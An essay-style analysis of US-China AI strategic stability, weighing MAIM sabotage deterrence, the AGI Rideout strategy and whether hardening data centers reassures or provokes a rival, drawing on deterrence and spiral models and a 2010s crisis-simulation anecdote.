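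Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that restraint is the rational choice for both countries. Even if they are right, each government still has to believe that the other sees it this way. That may be hard. In *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik reports that Chinese experts see an attempt to contain China in both American calls to slow AI down and American refusals to do so. People who interpret a proposal for restraint this way are unlikely to see a plan to bomb data centers as a limited warning.

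Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy responds to the belief that the first state with AGI would gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. If the United States could withstand a rival's breakthrough, it would have less reason to attack beforehand or to rush. They propose making American AI infrastructure more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. They do not present this as a way to win the race or slow it down, and most of it would not need China's agreement. But China might worry that ways to counter its weapons could also support an American attack.

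MAIM relies on AI projects being vulnerable to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect panic if states race in secret and heavily harden their projects. Vulnerability to sabotage restrains an ambitious state under the deterrence model, but under the spiral model it gives a frightened state another reason to hurry.

### Why hardening can reassure or provoke

On Mazarr's account, hardening a data center resembles hardening a missile silo. An enemy gains less by attacking it, and its owner can wait out a crisis without having to act first. Hardening should therefore calm both sides, as secure second-strike forces did in the Cold War.

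Hendrycks and Khoja see the danger in the work done inside the data center. An AI project in a hardened facility keeps advancing, whereas a missile in a silo does nothing until someone launches it. If the project could produce superintelligence, hardening would take away a rival state's last means of stopping it. A rival that feared an AI-enabled first strike could then feel less safe each time the other side reinforced its data center.

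Which account is right depends on what superintelligence can do. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect the countries that have them, China could tolerate a hardened American project. If sole control of superintelligence would bring dominance, hardening would protect a project that could make the United States dominant, whatever its intentions.

A move meant to reassure a rival may alarm it instead. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) recalls a crisis simulation from the 2010s in which the American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines, expecting to reassure Beijing. The Chinese team was alarmed because it thought the carrier was now ideally placed to attack and harder to hit. One exercise proves little about real governments, but a data center that becomes harder to destroy while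 its AI keeps improving could cause the same alarm.

Part of the disagreement comes from combining hardening with secrecy. Mazarr wants the United States to hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure, which conflicts with his proposal to offer China transparency. Secret data centers make a false alarm more likely, but thick walls and spare generators make an attack less useful without hiding anything. The United States could harden its known sites, declare new ones and let inspectors check for a recursion. China would lose some of its ability to sabotage American research, but it would have less reason to fear hidden projects.
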